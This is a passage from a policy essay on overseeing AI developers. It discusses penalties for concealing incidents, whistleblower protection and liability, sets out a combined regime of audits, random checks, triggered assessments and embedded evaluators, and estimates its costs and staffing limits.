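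Penalties for concealing an incident should exceed the penalties for the incident itself, or a developer has little to lose by staying silent. The concealment penalties should apply only to incidents that the developer knew about or chose not to look for, because penalizing a careful developer for missing an incident would punish bad luck.

Whistleblower protection makes incidents more likely to be discovered, because employees often know about incidents that left no trace outside the company. Bommasani and colleagues recommend it along with legal protection for outside researchers who test models and a system for reporting harm after release. Random checks of internal logs against the developer's list of incidents would make discovery even more likely.

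In Burnat and Davidson's economic model, legal liability for harm leads a company to take more precautions even if nobody is likely to detect a breach before the harm occurs. Liability is a useful backstop for ordinary harms but much weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and may not survive to be sued.

### A combined design

A regulator with about ten developers could give each method the job it does best.

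| Part | Its job | When it earns its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit of every developer | Find broken promises and missing tests | While developers are few and auditors can see original records |
| Random selection of figures, with undisclosed dates for tests | Stop developers from behaving well only when watched, and estimate how common misreporting is | When a developer could change its behaviour or its records quickly |
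| Triggered assessment | Settle a specific suspicion in depth | When trials show that honest developers rarely set off the trigger |
| Embedded evaluators | Find dangers inside the company before release | When a developer uses highly capable models internally and a failure could be irreversible |
| Credit, penalties and whistleblower protection | Keep incident reports flowing | Whenever reports can set off an assessment |

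Findings from each part should guide the others. An auditor who finds a score missing from a published report has grounds for a triggered assessment. If an assessment uncovers a faulty grader, other tests that used it can be given more weight in the random checks. Evaluators inside the company can propose near misses to add to the list of triggers. The regulator should also set a minimum sample for every reported figure.

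Money is unlikely to be the main limit. Ten audits at $1 million each, embedded teams at the three most advanced developers at $3 million each, and two triggered assessments at $3 million each would cost $25 million a year. That is 0.5% of the combined revenue of ten developers that each earn $500 million, and the largest earn far more. Skilled people are scarcer, since all of this work would draw on the same few specialists, and many of them would have to give up well-paid jobs at the companies they would examine.

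A regulator short of staff should start with the annual audits and choose part of their content at random, because these audits don't require suspicion and they cover every developer. It should add triggers as soon as trials have shown how much honest results vary, and ask for embedded evaluators first at the developers whose internal models could do the most damage. If the number of covered developers grows into the hundreds, the regulator will no longer be able to audit each one every year. Like OSHA, it would then have to rely more on triggers and random selection to decide which developers to assess.
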